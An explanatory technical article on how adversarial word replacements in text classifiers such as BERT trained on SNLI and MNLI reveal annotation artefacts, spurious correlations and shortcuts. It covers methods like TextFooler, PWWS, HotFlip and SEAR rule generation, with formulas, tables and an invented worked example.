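# Using adversarial word replacements to find dataset bias and shortcuts in text classifiers

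## What a changed prediction can reveal about training data

Adversarial word replacement tests text classifiers, which are models that assign one of a fixed set of labels to a text. A program replaces one word in the text and checks whether the predicted label changes. If the replacement should not have affected the label, the change is an error. Researchers collect these errors to identify which accidental word patterns a classifier learned from its training examples.

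The training data consists of labeled texts, such as film reviews that people marked as positive or negative. Training adjusts the classifier until its predictions match the labels as well as possible. Developers then measure its accuracy on a test set, usually examples they set aside at random from the same collection.

Researchers still study such classifiers. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) covers ones that detect toxic online comments, judge the sentiment of film reviews and compare the meaning of sentences. It also analyses a benchmark for reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people would like them. The data all come from research datasets, so they are little evidence of how widely companies use such systems. The toxicity results still show why the subject matters, because six of the ten surface patterns that the method picked out contained words for demographic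 groups.

Any pattern that predicts the labels can help a classifier during training, even if it is unrelated to the task. A *spurious correlation* is an association between a feature and a label that holds in the dataset but is not part of the task. For example, natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or is neutral towards another (the hypothesis). In MNLI, a standard dataset for this task, Ravuru and Srivastava found that the odds of contradiction are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" is present. But a hypothesis containing "never" can also be entailed, as "He never smokes" is by "He has not smoked a day in his life".

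A spurious correlation becomes a *shortcut* when a classifier learns to rely on it. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) describes an image classifier that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance by a metal token on the scan, and to base its predictions on that hospital's pneumonia rate.

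*Annotation artefacts* are spurious correlations that come from the way people wrote or labelled the examples. In SNLI, the other standard inference dataset, the word "cat" in a hypothesis is a sign of contradiction. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, suspect this is because many premises describe photographs of dogs, and someone who needs a false statement about a dog can write about a cat.

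*Dataset bias* is the wider term for any systematic way in which a dataset misrepresents the task, and it can arise without bad habits among annotators. For example, most photographs of cows also show grass, because cows graze. A classifier can therefore do well by detecting grass, but it will then fail to recognize a cow on a beach.

### Sentences written to order

SNLI is the best-studied case of annotation artefacts, partly because its makers published their instructions to annotators. *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference* (Bowman, Angeli and colleagues, 2015) describes collecting 570,152 sentence pairs from about 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each worker saw a photo's caption, but not the photo, and wrote three new captions, one for each label. The instructions gave an example for the caption "Two dogs are running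 through a field."

| Label | What the worker had to write | Example in the instructions | Words that came to mark the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment | A definitely true caption | There are animals outdoors. | animal, outdoors, outside, instrument, least |
| Neutral | A caption that might be true | Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | tall, sad, first, favorite |
| Contradiction | A definitely false caption | The pets are sitting on a couch. | nobody, no, sleeping, cat, tv |

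Gururangan and colleagues found the marker words using pointwise mutual information, which measures how much more often a word and a label occur together than they would by chance. Most of the words make sense as ways for workers to save effort. A worker can write a caption that must be true by changing "dog" to "animal", one that may be true by adding a detail such as a person's height or mood, and one that contradicts the original by using "sleeping", which is incompatible with almost any activity.

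The example in the instructions may itself have introduced some of the bias. It contains both "animals" and "outdoors", and its neutral caption adds a purpose ("to catch a stick"), a pattern that Gururangan and colleagues also observed among neutral hypotheses. They did not repeat the data collection with different instructions, so this explanation is plausible but not demonstrated.

To measure how much these habits reveal about the label, they trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, using only the words and word pairs they contained. The correct label depends on the premise, so on an unbiased dataset this classifier should do no better than always guessing the most common label. It scored 67.0% on the SNLI test set, where guessing the most common label scores 34.3%. On the two MNLI test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35% for the most common label. *Mitigating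 Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019) cites work by Poliak and colleagues in which hypothesis-only models did better than guessing the most common label on six of ten inference datasets.

Each example can still be correct when the dataset as a whole is skewed. "There are animals outdoors" does follow from the caption about the dogs. Bowman and colleagues had four more annotators label about a tenth of the pairs, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases. This kind of check can find wrong labels, but it can't find a skew in people's word choices, which shows up only across thousands of correct examples.

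Collecting more data doesn't remove the bias either. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple model of how the bias arises in a task with two labels. The model assumes that in unbiased language a word occurs equally often with either label. A person draws examples one at a time, and whenever the word appears with the label that feels wrong for it, the person discards the example with probability r and draws again. All examples with the matching label are kept, but only a share of 1 − r of the others is. The matching label therefore ends up on 1/(2 − r) of the examples that contain the word. With r = 0 this is one half, the unbiased share, and with r = 0.5 it is two thirds. The share doesn't depend on the size of the dataset, so a larger dataset only gives a more precise estimate of the same skewed share. Gardner and colleagues present the outcome as a reasonable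 approximation for many known biases, not the procedure as a description of how people actually write examples.

### A flip that test accuracy does not show

Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues (2018), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples*, trained an inference classifier on SNLI and used a search program to change words in the hypotheses. For the premise "A runner wearing purple strives for the finish line" and the hypothesis "A runner wants to head for the finish line", the classifier predicted entailment ("definitely true") with 86% confidence. When the program replaced "runner" in the hypothesis with the near-synonym "racer", the classifier switched to contradiction ("definitely false"), though with only 43% confidence, which is low even with three possible labels.

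A *flip* is a change of this kind on a text that the classifier first labelled correctly. An *attack* is an automatic search for replacements that cause flips.

The same classifier scored 83% on the SNLI test set, close to the best results of the time. An ordinary test set presents each sentence in only one wording, so it contains no second copy with "racer" in it. It also comes from the same workers as the training data, who followed the same instructions. Bowman and colleagues ensured that no photo caption appeared in both the training and the test data, so a classifier can't raise its score by memorising premises. But the workers' writing habits appear in both, and a classifier that relies on them scores higher as a result.

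Geirhos and colleagues show the general problem with a toy example. They trained a network to tell stars from moons, using pictures in which the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. Rules based on shape, location or the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller) would all do well on new pictures of the same sort. Only pictures with the objects in new places revealed that the network had learned location.

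Gururangan and colleagues ran a partial version of such a test on SNLI. They split the test set into "Easy" examples, which the hypothesis-only classifier had labelled correctly, and "Hard" examples, which it had mislabelled. The best of the three full inference models they tried scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the Easy examples and 72.7% on the Hard ones. They interpreted this gap as heavy reliance on artefacts. That is probably right, although the Hard examples may also be harder for other reasons. The model must also have learned something about the relation between the two sentences, because 72.7% is still far above guessing.

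### Four questions for a flip

A single flip is weak evidence about the training data. "Racer" might be a rare word that the classifier never learned to handle, for example. Before a flip counts as evidence of dataset bias, each of these questions needs the answer yes:

1. Does the replacement leave the correct label unchanged?
2. Does the training data associate the two words with different labels?
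3. Does that association cause the flip?
4. Is the association foreign to the task?

Sometimes it is obvious whether a replacement changes the correct label. *HotFlip* (2017), which introduced a method for finding replacements, notes that changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" changes the sentiment, so a classifier's prediction should change too. A replacement can also make a text false without changing its correct label. In *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020) changed "President Bush" to "Chairman Bush" in a news item about tax cuts. The new wording is false, but the article's topic, which the classifier had to identify, stays the same. The correct label in the "racer" example also seems unchanged, though apparently nobody has checked this with readers. Alzantot and colleagues had volunteers judge altered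 film reviews, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label, but they report no such study for the inference pairs.

To test the association with labels, someone would have to count the labels of the SNLI training hypotheses that contain each word and see whether "racer" appears more often with contradiction and "runner" with entailment. Alzantot and colleagues had no reason to do this, since they wanted to know whether the attack worked. If both words had the same mix of labels, the flip would need another explanation.

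Even a strong association may play no part in the flip. "Runner" also occurs in the premise, so replacing it removes a word that the two sentences shared, and the flip may come from the lost overlap rather than from anything about "racer". Ravuru and Srivastava found that word overlap is one of the patterns inference classifiers rely on. They edited sentence pairs to remove each of ten patterns, kept the correct label, and measured whether the classifier's probability for the label associated with the pattern fell. It fell for nine of the ten patterns with BERT, a widely used pretrained language model, and for six with RoBERTa, a related model. Neither model relied on the pattern that combined "always" or "every" in the premise with "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, although its odds ratio for its label was 10.01, compared with 2.86 for "never" alone.

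An older experiment seems to point the other way. *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020) reports that BERT scored 35.5% on MNLI test pairs with the premises deleted, about the same as always predicting the most common label. The paper takes this as a sign that BERT does not exploit the artefacts, but a classifier that gave the same answer to every incomplete pair would score the same. The edits by Ravuru and Srivastava are better evidence because they leave both sentences in place, although an edit can never hold everything else in a sentence fixed.

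Statistics alone can't show whether an association is irrelevant to the task. In two datasets of film reviews, Ravuru and Srivastava found word patterns with average odds ratios of about 5, which makes them look worse than "never" in MNLI. But these patterns are mostly sentiment words, and sentiment is what the task measures. An example from *HotFlip* shows how a changed prediction can be misdiagnosed for this reason. Replacing "good" with "terrific" in a very negative review changed the classifier's answer to positive. This was an error, since the correct label was still negative. But "terrific" would be associated with praise in any fair sample of reviews, so the classifier had given a relevant word too much weight rather than learned an accident of the dataset.

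Researchers disagree about where to draw this line. Gardner and colleagues take the strictest view, that in language understanding *every* correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. A competent reader knows that "amazing" can occur in a sarcastic or negated sentence and would not judge a review by that word alone. They also concede that exploiting "amazing" is useful if the aim is only to sort reviews accurately. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) finds several competing definitions of spurious correlation in use, including one that covers features which work for particular examples but fail in general. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, argues that nearly every word will correlate with some label, often even when changing the word would not change the correct label, and that deciding which correlations are a real threat requires knowledge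 of the subject. Eisenstein's position seems more workable for diagnosis, because if every correlation counts as bias, the answer to the last question is always yes and no longer distinguishes "never" from "terrific".

### Diagnosis and security testing

Most attacks were not originally designed as diagnostic tools. Alzantot and colleagues describe an attacker who can send texts to a classifier and see its predictions but knows nothing about its design or training data. Their program succeeded on 97% of the film reviews and 70% of the inference pairs it tried. In a security test, any changed prediction counts as long as readers would still give the text its original label, whether the change comes from a rare word or a skewed dataset. A high success rate therefore shows that the classifier is fragile but doesn't show why.

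In *MINIMAL*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) put the word "nobody" in front of SNLI hypotheses, and one model's accuracy on entailment pairs fell from about 91% to 0.06%. The drop is alarming for security, and it is also a clue about the data, since "nobody" is one of the words that Gururangan and colleagues had found to mark contradiction. The result is harder to interpret than a replacement would be, because a hypothesis that begins with a stray "nobody" is ungrammatical, and a reader might well take the word as a negation, in which case the correct label has changed too.

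Diagnostic work uses the same searches to explain predictions and find bugs. *AllenNLP Interpret* (2019), a toolkit for explaining the predictions of language models, includes the *HotFlip* method to show how a prediction would change if certain words were different. Other methods collect many flips and generalise them into replacement rules. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) summarises one such method, in which people then select the rules they consider bugs. Yuan and colleagues derived their rules from attacks on several models at once. The altered article about "Chairman Bush", in which they had also exchanged "keep" for "preserve", fooled all 63 classifiers in their study. These differed in architecture, size and how they split text into units, but they had all learned from the same news articles.

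## Choosing candidate words and running the search

A diagnostic search starts from texts that the classifier labels correctly, because a replacement can't have caused an error that was already there. Alzantot and colleagues drew their 1,000 film reviews and 500 inference pairs only from test examples that their classifiers had labelled correctly. For each text, a program then ranks the words by influence, lists candidate replacements, filters out unsuitable ones, runs the classifier on the remaining versions and logs the results.

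Each run of the classifier on one text is a *query*, and queries usually account for most of the computation. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) count the possible altered versions of a text when an attack may change any number of words. A text of W words with T candidates for each has (T + 1)^W − 1 altered versions, because each word can either stay or take one of its T replacements. For 20 words and 10 candidates, that is about 6.7 × 10^20. If only one word may change, there are W × T versions, or 200 in this example, and a program can test them all.

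### Ranking words by influence

Most attacks allow many changes, so they need a way to decide which words to try first. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, an attack that deletes each word in turn and measures how far the probability of the correct label falls. If P(x) is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct label of text x, the influence of the i-th word is

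I(wᵢ) = P(x) − P(x without wᵢ)

If deleting a word changes the predicted label, TextFooler also adds the rise in the new label's probability to the word's score, which moves the word up the ranking. A common variant replaces the word with an unknown-word placeholder instead of deleting it, so that the other words keep their positions. Both versions need one query per word and a classifier that reports probabilities as well as labels.

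An influential word may have no synonym that affects the classifier. PWWS, the attack that Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) describe in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, therefore combines two measurements. It computes the unknown-word score for each word, which it calls the saliency S(wᵢ). It also tries every candidate for that word and records the largest drop in the correct label's probability, ΔPᵢ. The ranking score is

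H(wᵢ) = softmax(S)ᵢ × ΔPᵢ, where softmax(S)ᵢ = e^S(wᵢ) / Σⱼ e^S(wⱼ)

The softmax turns the saliencies into positive weights that add up to 1. PWWS then replaces words in descending order of H until the label changes.

The order in which PWWS replaces words depends mostly on the drops ΔPᵢ and less on the saliency weights. Two saliencies from the same text can differ by at most 1, since each is the same starting probability minus another probability. One word's weight can therefore be at most e (about 2.7) times another's, and saliencies of 0.12 and 0.01 give weights that differ by only 12%. To find the drops, PWWS tests every single-word replacement in the text, and a diagnostic search needs only these tests. The attack uses the results only to set its order, then changes several words at once.

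*HotFlip* estimates the effect of a swap without running the classifier on it. The method represents each position in the text as a list with one entry per vocabulary word: 1 for the word that stands there and 0 for all others. It then computes the gradient of the loss, that is, how fast the classifier's error would grow if each entry rose slightly. Replacing word a with word b lowers one entry from 1 to 0 and raises another from 0 to 1, so the estimated change in the loss is

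gᵢ(b) − gᵢ(a)

where gᵢ(w) is the gradient for word w at position i. One forward pass through the classifier and one backward pass give this estimate for every possible swap in the text. The price is access to the classifier's internals, and the estimate can be wrong, because a gradient describes small changes and exchanging a word is not a small change. A program should therefore use it to choose which swaps to test and should log only the tested results.

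| Method | What it measures | Access needed | Cost for W words with T candidates each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion or unknown word | Effect of losing the word | Probabilities | W queries |
| PWWS | Effect of losing the word and of its best replacement | Probabilities | W + W × T queries |
| HotFlip estimate | Approximate effect of every swap | Gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Exhaustive single-word test | Exact effect of every candidate | Labels (probabilities for the score change) | W × T queries |

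These costs leave out the one query on the original text.

The ranking helps less when the attack may change more words, because the attack can then make up for poor choices. Jin and colleagues replaced their ranking with a random order and held the share of changed words fixed. BERT's accuracy under attack on short film reviews was 68.3% with the random order, compared with 11.5% with the ranking. Yoo and colleagues let the random-order attack keep changing words. With WordNet synonyms on the same kind of reviews, it flipped 53.4% of the texts, almost as many as the deletion ranking (54.0%).

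When the goal is diagnosis, a ranking can also miss a shortcut, because it scores the word being replaced and the shortcut may lie in the replacement. In *Single Word Change is All You Need*, Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024) found that inserting "online" repeatedly made a classifier mistake business news for technology news. No deletion score could have identified "online", because the word was not in the original articles. If the budget allows, it's safer to test every word and use the ranking only to set the order.

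### Sources of candidate words

PWWS takes its synonyms from WordNet, a large lexical database of English. In a news item about South Korea, it changed "nuclear" to "atomic". WordNet lists synonyms for every sense of a word, so some candidates fit a different sense from the one in the text. WordNet also lacks recent slang and most names.

PWWS has a separate rule for names, which replaces each one with the most frequent name of the same type (a place for a place, say) in texts with other labels. This is an efficient way to cause flips, but the results need care in a diagnostic search. Because the replacement names are chosen for being common under other labels, a high flip rate for them can't be compared with the rate for ordinary synonyms. The widely used attack library TextAttack leaves this rule out of its version of PWWS because the rule requires the full dataset and its labels in advance.

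Many other attacks use word vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for words that occur in similar contexts. Opposites such as "good" and "bad" also occur in similar contexts, so ordinary vectors place some of them close together. *Counter-fitting* adjusts the vectors to pull synonyms together and push opposites apart. Alzantot and colleagues take the eight nearest neighbours of a word within a fixed distance, while TextFooler takes up to 50 whose cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) is above 0.7. The longer list covers more of the vocabulary but includes more poor substitutes. Without its sentence filter, TextFooler replaced "place" with "mise" and "expressive" with "diction".

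The neighbour lists are the same whatever sentence the word appears in. A masked language model, which learns to predict a hidden word from its context, can produce candidates that fit the sentence. BAE and CLARE, two attacks that Xu and colleagues tested, work this way. Such a model can produce "film" where a thesaurus has nothing suitable, but a word that fits the gap may not mean the same as the original. Both "good" and "terrible" are natural after "this was a", so these candidates need a stricter check of meaning than dictionary synonyms do.

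A prompted large language model can account for both context and meaning. *FDLLM* (2025), a paper about identifying which language model wrote a text, uses an external language model to generate synonyms in context for a few rare content words and leaves frequent words unchanged. That restriction would be a mistake in a diagnostic search, since a shortcut that affects many texts probably involves frequent words. A language model may also give different synonyms on each run, but storing its list once and reusing it for every text makes the search repeatable.

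The source of candidate words has a large effect on the number of flips. Yoo and colleagues attacked BERT on restaurant and business reviews, using the same greedy search with three sources. The attack succeeded on 39.5% of the texts with counter-fitted neighbours, 63.2% with WordNet and 93.2% with HowNet, a database that describes words by basic units of meaning. With counter-fitted neighbours, changing the search algorithm moved the success rate only between 29.9% and 47.2%. The filters differed slightly between sources, so the choice of source may not explain the whole difference. Two classifiers' flip rates are weak evidence of which is more biased unless both searches used the same candidates and filters.

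### Filtering the candidates

A part-of-speech filter keeps a candidate only if it belongs to the same word class as the original, such as noun or verb. This removes many ungrammatical replacements with little computation, but it doesn't check meaning, so "bad" can replace "good" because both are adjectives. The software that assigns the classes also makes mistakes with words that can belong to more than one.

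Most programs also skip stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "when". This protects the grammar, but TextFooler's list includes the negation word "none". Negation words are among the strongest known artefacts in inference data, so using a standard stop-word list can hide some of the shortcuts that the search is meant to find. Replacing a negation usually changes the correct label too, so it is probably better to test negations separately with hand-written replacements than to include them in an automatic search.

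Sentence similarity filters turn the original and altered texts into vectors and reject the replacement if the vectors are too far apart. Their strictness varies with the length of the text. On short film reviews, removing this filter from TextFooler lowered BERT's accuracy under attack from 11.5% to 6.2%, so the filter had been blocking many successful replacements. On SNLI, where hypotheses average eight words, removing it lowered accuracy only from 4.0% to 3.6%. Jin and colleagues attribute this smaller effect to the similarity model, which is less sensitive to changes of meaning in sentences under about 20 words. They also found that the similarity score falls almost in proportion to the share of words changed, so almost any single replacement in a 200-word review is likely to pass. Comparing only the words near the replacement would be a stricter test.

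Fluency filters use a language model to score how likely the new word is in its context. Alzantot and colleagues keep the four most likely of their eight neighbours. This removes odd and very rare words, which are weak evidence of dataset bias when they flip a prediction. A word that reverses the meaning can still pass the filter if the text reads naturally.

Strict filters can leave too few successful replacements to reveal patterns. *HotFlip* required a cosine similarity above 0.8 and the same part of speech, and excluded stop words and other forms of the same word. With one or two replacements per text, it flipped the prediction for only 41 sentences, 2% of those classified correctly in a film-review test set. That is few enough to read by hand but too few to show which words cause flips repeatedly. One option is to search with looser filters and log which filters each candidate passed,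 which makes it possible to apply stricter ones later without rerunning the classifier.

### Why diagnosis changes one word at a time

Most early attacks on word-level classifiers changed several words. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of 60 versions of a text, each starting with one replacement. In each of up to 20 rounds, it picks pairs of versions, favouring those that have moved the classifier furthest towards the wrong label. It then mixes each pair's words at random and makes one more replacement in the result. Successful versions had 14.7% of the words changed in film reviews cut to 100 words, and 23% in inference hypotheses.

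In one successful attack, the classifier first labelled a negative review correctly with 78% confidence, then predicted positive with 59.8% confidence after the program replaced five words. The program changed "terrible" to "horrific" twice and to "horrifying" once, "considered" to "regarded", and "kids" to "youngsters". Any one of these changes could have caused most of the shift, or the flip might have needed several together. "Horrific" might have appeared in favourable reviews of horror films, for example, or "youngsters" in praise of family films. The five changes give 32 possible combinations, two of which had already been tested, so finding out which changes mattered would take up to 30 more queries for this review alone.

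Changing words one after another until the label flips does not reveal which replacement mattered most. If the label flips at the fourth replacement, the first three may have brought the classifier close to its threshold, and the fourth may have had the smallest effect. TextFooler also stops at the first position where a flip occurs and, if several candidates cause one, keeps only the candidate with the highest sentence similarity. This is sensible for an attacker, who needs only one success, but it discards other flips that someone diagnosing the classifier would want to count.

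Some attacks do reduce the number of words they change. *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) deals with classifiers that return only a label, so there is no probability to guide the search. The program replaces up to 30% of the words with random synonyms until the label changes, then restores original words as long as the label stays changed. The remaining replacements are closer to a cause of the label change, but they depend on the random start and the order of restoration.

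Testing every single-word replacement avoids these problems, because each result compares two texts that differ by one word. On short texts, it can take about as many queries as TextFooler, which used an average of 166 per text against BERT on film reviews of about 20 words. Testing eight candidates for each of 20 words would take 160. Longer texts need more queries, but the exhaustive test is usually still practical for a researcher who runs the classifier locally.

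Single-word tests miss effects that depend on two words together, and in a long review, replacing one word may never be enough to change the label. The change in predicted probability is then more informative than whether the label changes. A replacement that lowers the probability from 99% to 60% has a much larger effect than one that lowers it from 51% to 49%, but only the second changes the label.

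### How often a single word is enough

Xu and colleagues found that many successful examples from existing attacks on BERT changed only one word, although the attacks were free to change more. On short film reviews, 49.2% of TextFooler's successes and 66.2% of CLARE's changed a single word, compared with 17.0% and 38.6% on news articles.

They then defined a measure for single-word changes. Take all the texts that a classifier labels correctly and one word w from its vocabulary. Put w in place of each word of a text in turn, and count the text if at least one of these versions gets a wrong label. The *flip capability* of w, written κ(w), is the share of texts that count. The classifier's *single-word robustness*, ρ, is the share of all text-word pairs in which no position produces a flip, which makes it one minus the average flip capability:

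ρ = 1 − (1/|V|) × Σ κ(w), summed over all words w in the vocabulary V

Xu and colleagues calculated the exact values for BERT by testing all of its roughly 30,000 vocabulary entries. This took 197 hours on one GPU for news topics and 115 hours for film reviews.

| | News topics | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Single-word robustness ρ | 90.9% | 83.8% |
| Average flip capability | 9.1% | 16.2% |
| Flip capability that 95% of words reach | at least 6.5% | at least 12.4% |
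| Flip capability of the top 0.1% of words | up to 38.7% | up to 49.4% |

They also developed a faster estimate of ρ based on gradients. It blanks out each position in turn, uses the gradient there to predict which words are most likely to cause a flip, and tests these until a set number of attempts in a row fail. Because it misses some flips, it gives an upper bound on ρ of 91.5% for news and 86.4% for film reviews. Blanking the position first gave estimates closer to the exact values than taking the gradient on the original sentence, as *HotFlip* does.

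Classifiers with similar accuracy can also differ widely in estimated robustness. BERT's accuracy was 93.7% on news topics and 94.5% on a hate speech dataset, but its single-word robustness was 91.5% on the first and only 72.6% on the second. These figures come from training texts. On film reviews, single-word robustness was 77.2% for test texts, nine points lower than for training texts, so a search that uses only training texts may make a classifier look more robust than it is.

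The κ values of individual words are more useful for diagnosing dataset bias than the robustness measure. Low robustness alone isn't evidence of bias, because the measure also counts replacements that change the correct label, and longer texts offer more positions where a replacement can flip the classification. A word that flips the classification of many texts and has no obvious connection to the task is a good candidate to look up in the training data, and there may be few such words to check. Xu and colleagues flipped the classification of 82.7% of the news articles with one replacement per text from a list of just 50 high-κ words, while keeping the sentence similarity above 0.8.

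### Recent searches and prompted models

Bouri and Saoud (2025), in *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP*, call synonym replacement the most widely adopted kind of word-level attack. Their paper and *S-GBT* (2026) both build synonym sets from nearest neighbours in a vector space. Both aim to guarantee that no combination of synonyms changes the prediction, which is a security goal. *A Grey-box Text Attack Framework using Explainable AI* (2025) comes closer to diagnosis. It chooses words with LIME, a tool that estimates each word's contribution to a prediction, then tries one WordNet replacement and changes more words only if that fails. One of its examples replaces "Average" with "average", so a program should ignore capitalization when checking whether a word has been replaced.

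A large language model can also classify text if prompted to choose a label. *Confidence Elicitation* (2025) attacks such models with word replacements and compares its method with several others. One baseline prompts the model itself to rewrite the text with synonyms while keeping the meaning, then checks whether the model mislabels the result, and repeats this up to twenty times. The rewrite can change several words at once, so its flips have the same weakness as the genetic attack's.

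Even with single-word tests, flips are harder to trace to a dataset when the model is prompted than when it is a classifier trained on a known dataset such as SNLI, whose examples can be checked. A prompted model may never have trained on the labelled examples, and its flips may come from its general training text or the wording of the prompt. To diagnose a particular dataset, it makes more sense to run the search on a fine-tuned model, which is a pretrained model trained further on that dataset's labelled examples. If the aim is to study a prompted model, the log should also record the exact prompt, and each test needs repeating when the model's answers vary from run to run.

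### A worked search

All figures in this example are invented. A classifier labels film reviews as positive or negative. It correctly labels the review "This film gives its young cast plenty to do." as positive, with a probability of 0.64.

Excluding stop words leaves five words to test. Without "film" the probability is 0.52, so the deletion score of "film" is 0.12. The other scores are 0.09 for "plenty", 0.04 for "cast", 0.02 for "gives" and 0.01 for "young". Scoring the words takes five queries, and "film" ranks first.

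The program then collects candidates from WordNet. For "cast", these include "throw" and "mould". The part-of-speech filter removes "throw" because it tags the word as a verb. "Mould" passes this filter as a noun but fails the sentence similarity check. Six candidates remain for the five words, and the program tests each one separately in the original sentence. Replacing "film" with "movie" lowers the probability of the positive label from 0.64 to 0.41 and changes the predicted label. None of the other five replacements changes it.

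A negative review, "The movie wastes its famous cast", goes through the same procedure. The log below contains all six results from the positive review and two from the negative one. The change in score is the correct label's probability after the replacement minus its probability before.

| Label | Original word | New word | Change in score | Flip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | film | movie | −0.23 | Yes |
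| Positive | film | picture | −0.05 | No |
| Positive | plenty | lots | −0.11 | No |
| Positive | cast | ensemble | +0.06 | No |
| Positive | gives | offers | +0.02 | No |
| Positive | young | youthful | −0.02 | No |
| Negative | movie | film | −0.19 | Yes |
| Negative | famous | renowned | −0.04 | No |

The label column matters because the two flips run in opposite directions. "Movie" pushed the positive review towards negative, and "film" pushed the negative review towards positive. We would expect this if the classifier associates "film" with praise and "movie" with criticism. If it were just sensitive to any change at that position, "picture" should have had a larger effect than −0.05.

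Two texts are too few to establish a pattern. The log also has to include replacements that don't change the classifier's prediction, because if replacing "film" with "movie" flips the prediction for 30 reviews, that is much stronger evidence of a pattern when the program tried it on 40 reviews than when it tried it on 4,000.

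## Generalising single flips into rules that people can check

A log of single-word tests can hold thousands of flips, and many of them repeat the same replacement in different texts. A *replacement rule* combines these repeats into one instruction to replace word w with word v, sometimes only under one label or in one grammatical context. A person can check twenty rules in a few minutes, but not thousands of separate flips.

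In *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) developed a method that automatically finds rules, which they call SEARs, for people to vet. The method needs only a model's answers, not its probabilities or gradients. They applied it to a film-review classifier, a reading-comprehension model and a model that answers questions about photographs. The photograph model isn't purely a text classifier, since it also takes an image as input. But it chooses one of four answers offered with each question, so a program can reword the question and check whether the answer changes.

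### Scoring paraphrases

The search starts from paraphrases of whole sentences rather than a list of synonyms. Translation models turn an English sentence into Portuguese and French, and other models translate the results back into English. Ribeiro and colleagues show an example in their conference slides, where "Good movie!" becomes "Bom filme!" and "Bon film!". Translating these back gives "Good movie" a probability of 0.35, "Good film" 0.34, "Great movie" 0.1 and "Movie good" 0.001. Translation models learn to produce natural sentences, so a paraphrase can get a low probability either because its meaning changed or because it is bad English.

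These probabilities aren't comparable between sentences. As a paraphrase of "good movie", "great movie" has a probability of 0.1, while "great" as a paraphrase of "good" alone has 0.2. The change is the same, but "good movie" has a close rival in "good film" that takes up much of the probability. The method therefore divides by the probability of getting the original sentence back:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′ | x) / P(x | x))

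Here x is the original, x′ is the paraphrase, and P(x′ | x) is the probability that the round trip turns x into x′. Dividing 0.1 by 0.35 and 0.2 by 0.7 gives 0.29 in both cases.

A paraphrase counts as equivalent if S is at least a threshold τ. To set τ, Ribeiro and colleagues had crowd workers judge a set of altered sentences and chose the value that best separated the equivalent ones from the rest, 0.0008. This is very lenient, since a paraphrase can be 1,250 times less probable than the original sentence and still pass. If the figures on the slide are realistic, even "Movie good" would pass, with a score of about 0.003.

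For each text that the model handles correctly, the program tries paraphrases until the answer changes or the scores drop below τ. For example, the model correctly answered "pink" when asked "What color is the tray?" about a photograph. Its answer changed to "green" for "What colour is the tray?", "Which color is the tray?", "What color is it?" and "How color is tray?". The last question is ungrammatical, so that change doesn't count as evidence.

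### From one flip to a short list of rules

Suppose the model's answer to "What color is it?" changes when "What" becomes "Which". The program first finds the shortest run of words that differs and writes the rule What → Which. It then adds versions that include the neighbouring word, such as What color → Which color. Finally, it replaces some words with part-of-speech tags, which gives What NOUN → Which NOUN and WP color → Which color, where WP is the tag for question pronouns such as "what" and "who". A tag can appear on the right only if it also appears on the left, because otherwise there would be no word to put in its place.

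The next step keeps a rule only if at least 90% of the sentences it produces are equivalent to the originals according to S. What → Which fails because it also turns "What is he doing?" into "Which is he doing?". What NOUN → Which NOUN avoids such sentences by applying only when a noun follows, so it passes.

The remaining candidates overlap heavily, so the program picks a small set that covers many different texts. The table below shows how this works for 1,000 correctly answered questions. The flips for What NOUN → Which NOUN and color → colour match the published rates of 3.9% and 2.2%. All other figures are invented.

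| Candidate rule | Questions it applies to | Equivalent after replacement | Questions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| What → Which | 600 | 45% | 70 |
| What NOUN → Which NOUN | 250 | 96% | 39 |
| What color → Which color | 90 | 99% | 16 |
| color → colour | 95 | 100% | 22 |

The bare rule causes the most flips, but the filter has already removed it. From the others, the program looks for a set R of at most B rules that maximises

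Σₓ max over r in R of S(x, r(x)) × SEA(x, r(x))

where r(x) is the text after applying rule r, and SEA is 1 if the new text is equivalent and flips the prediction, and 0 otherwise. Each text counts only once, at the highest similarity that any chosen rule achieves on it. The weighting also makes up for some of the leniency of τ, since a flip with a score of 0.001 adds almost nothing to the total.

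Finding the best set exactly takes too long when there are many candidates, so the program works greedily, adding the rule with the largest gain at each step. If every flip in the table has a score of 1, it first takes What NOUN → Which NOUN, for a gain of 39. What color → Which color then adds nothing, because all 16 of its questions are among those 39. The rule color → colour also flips some of those 39, such as the tray question in the real data. If the overlap is 8 questions, the rule still adds 14, and the program takes it second.

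This procedure always reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. At any step, adding all B rules from the best set would close the gap between the current total and the best one. So one of those rules must close at least 1/B of the gap by itself, and the greedy choice closes at least as much. After B steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/B)^B of the best total, which is always less than 1/e. The guarantee covers only the total as S measures it, so it may not hold for the true total if S measures meaning incorrectly.

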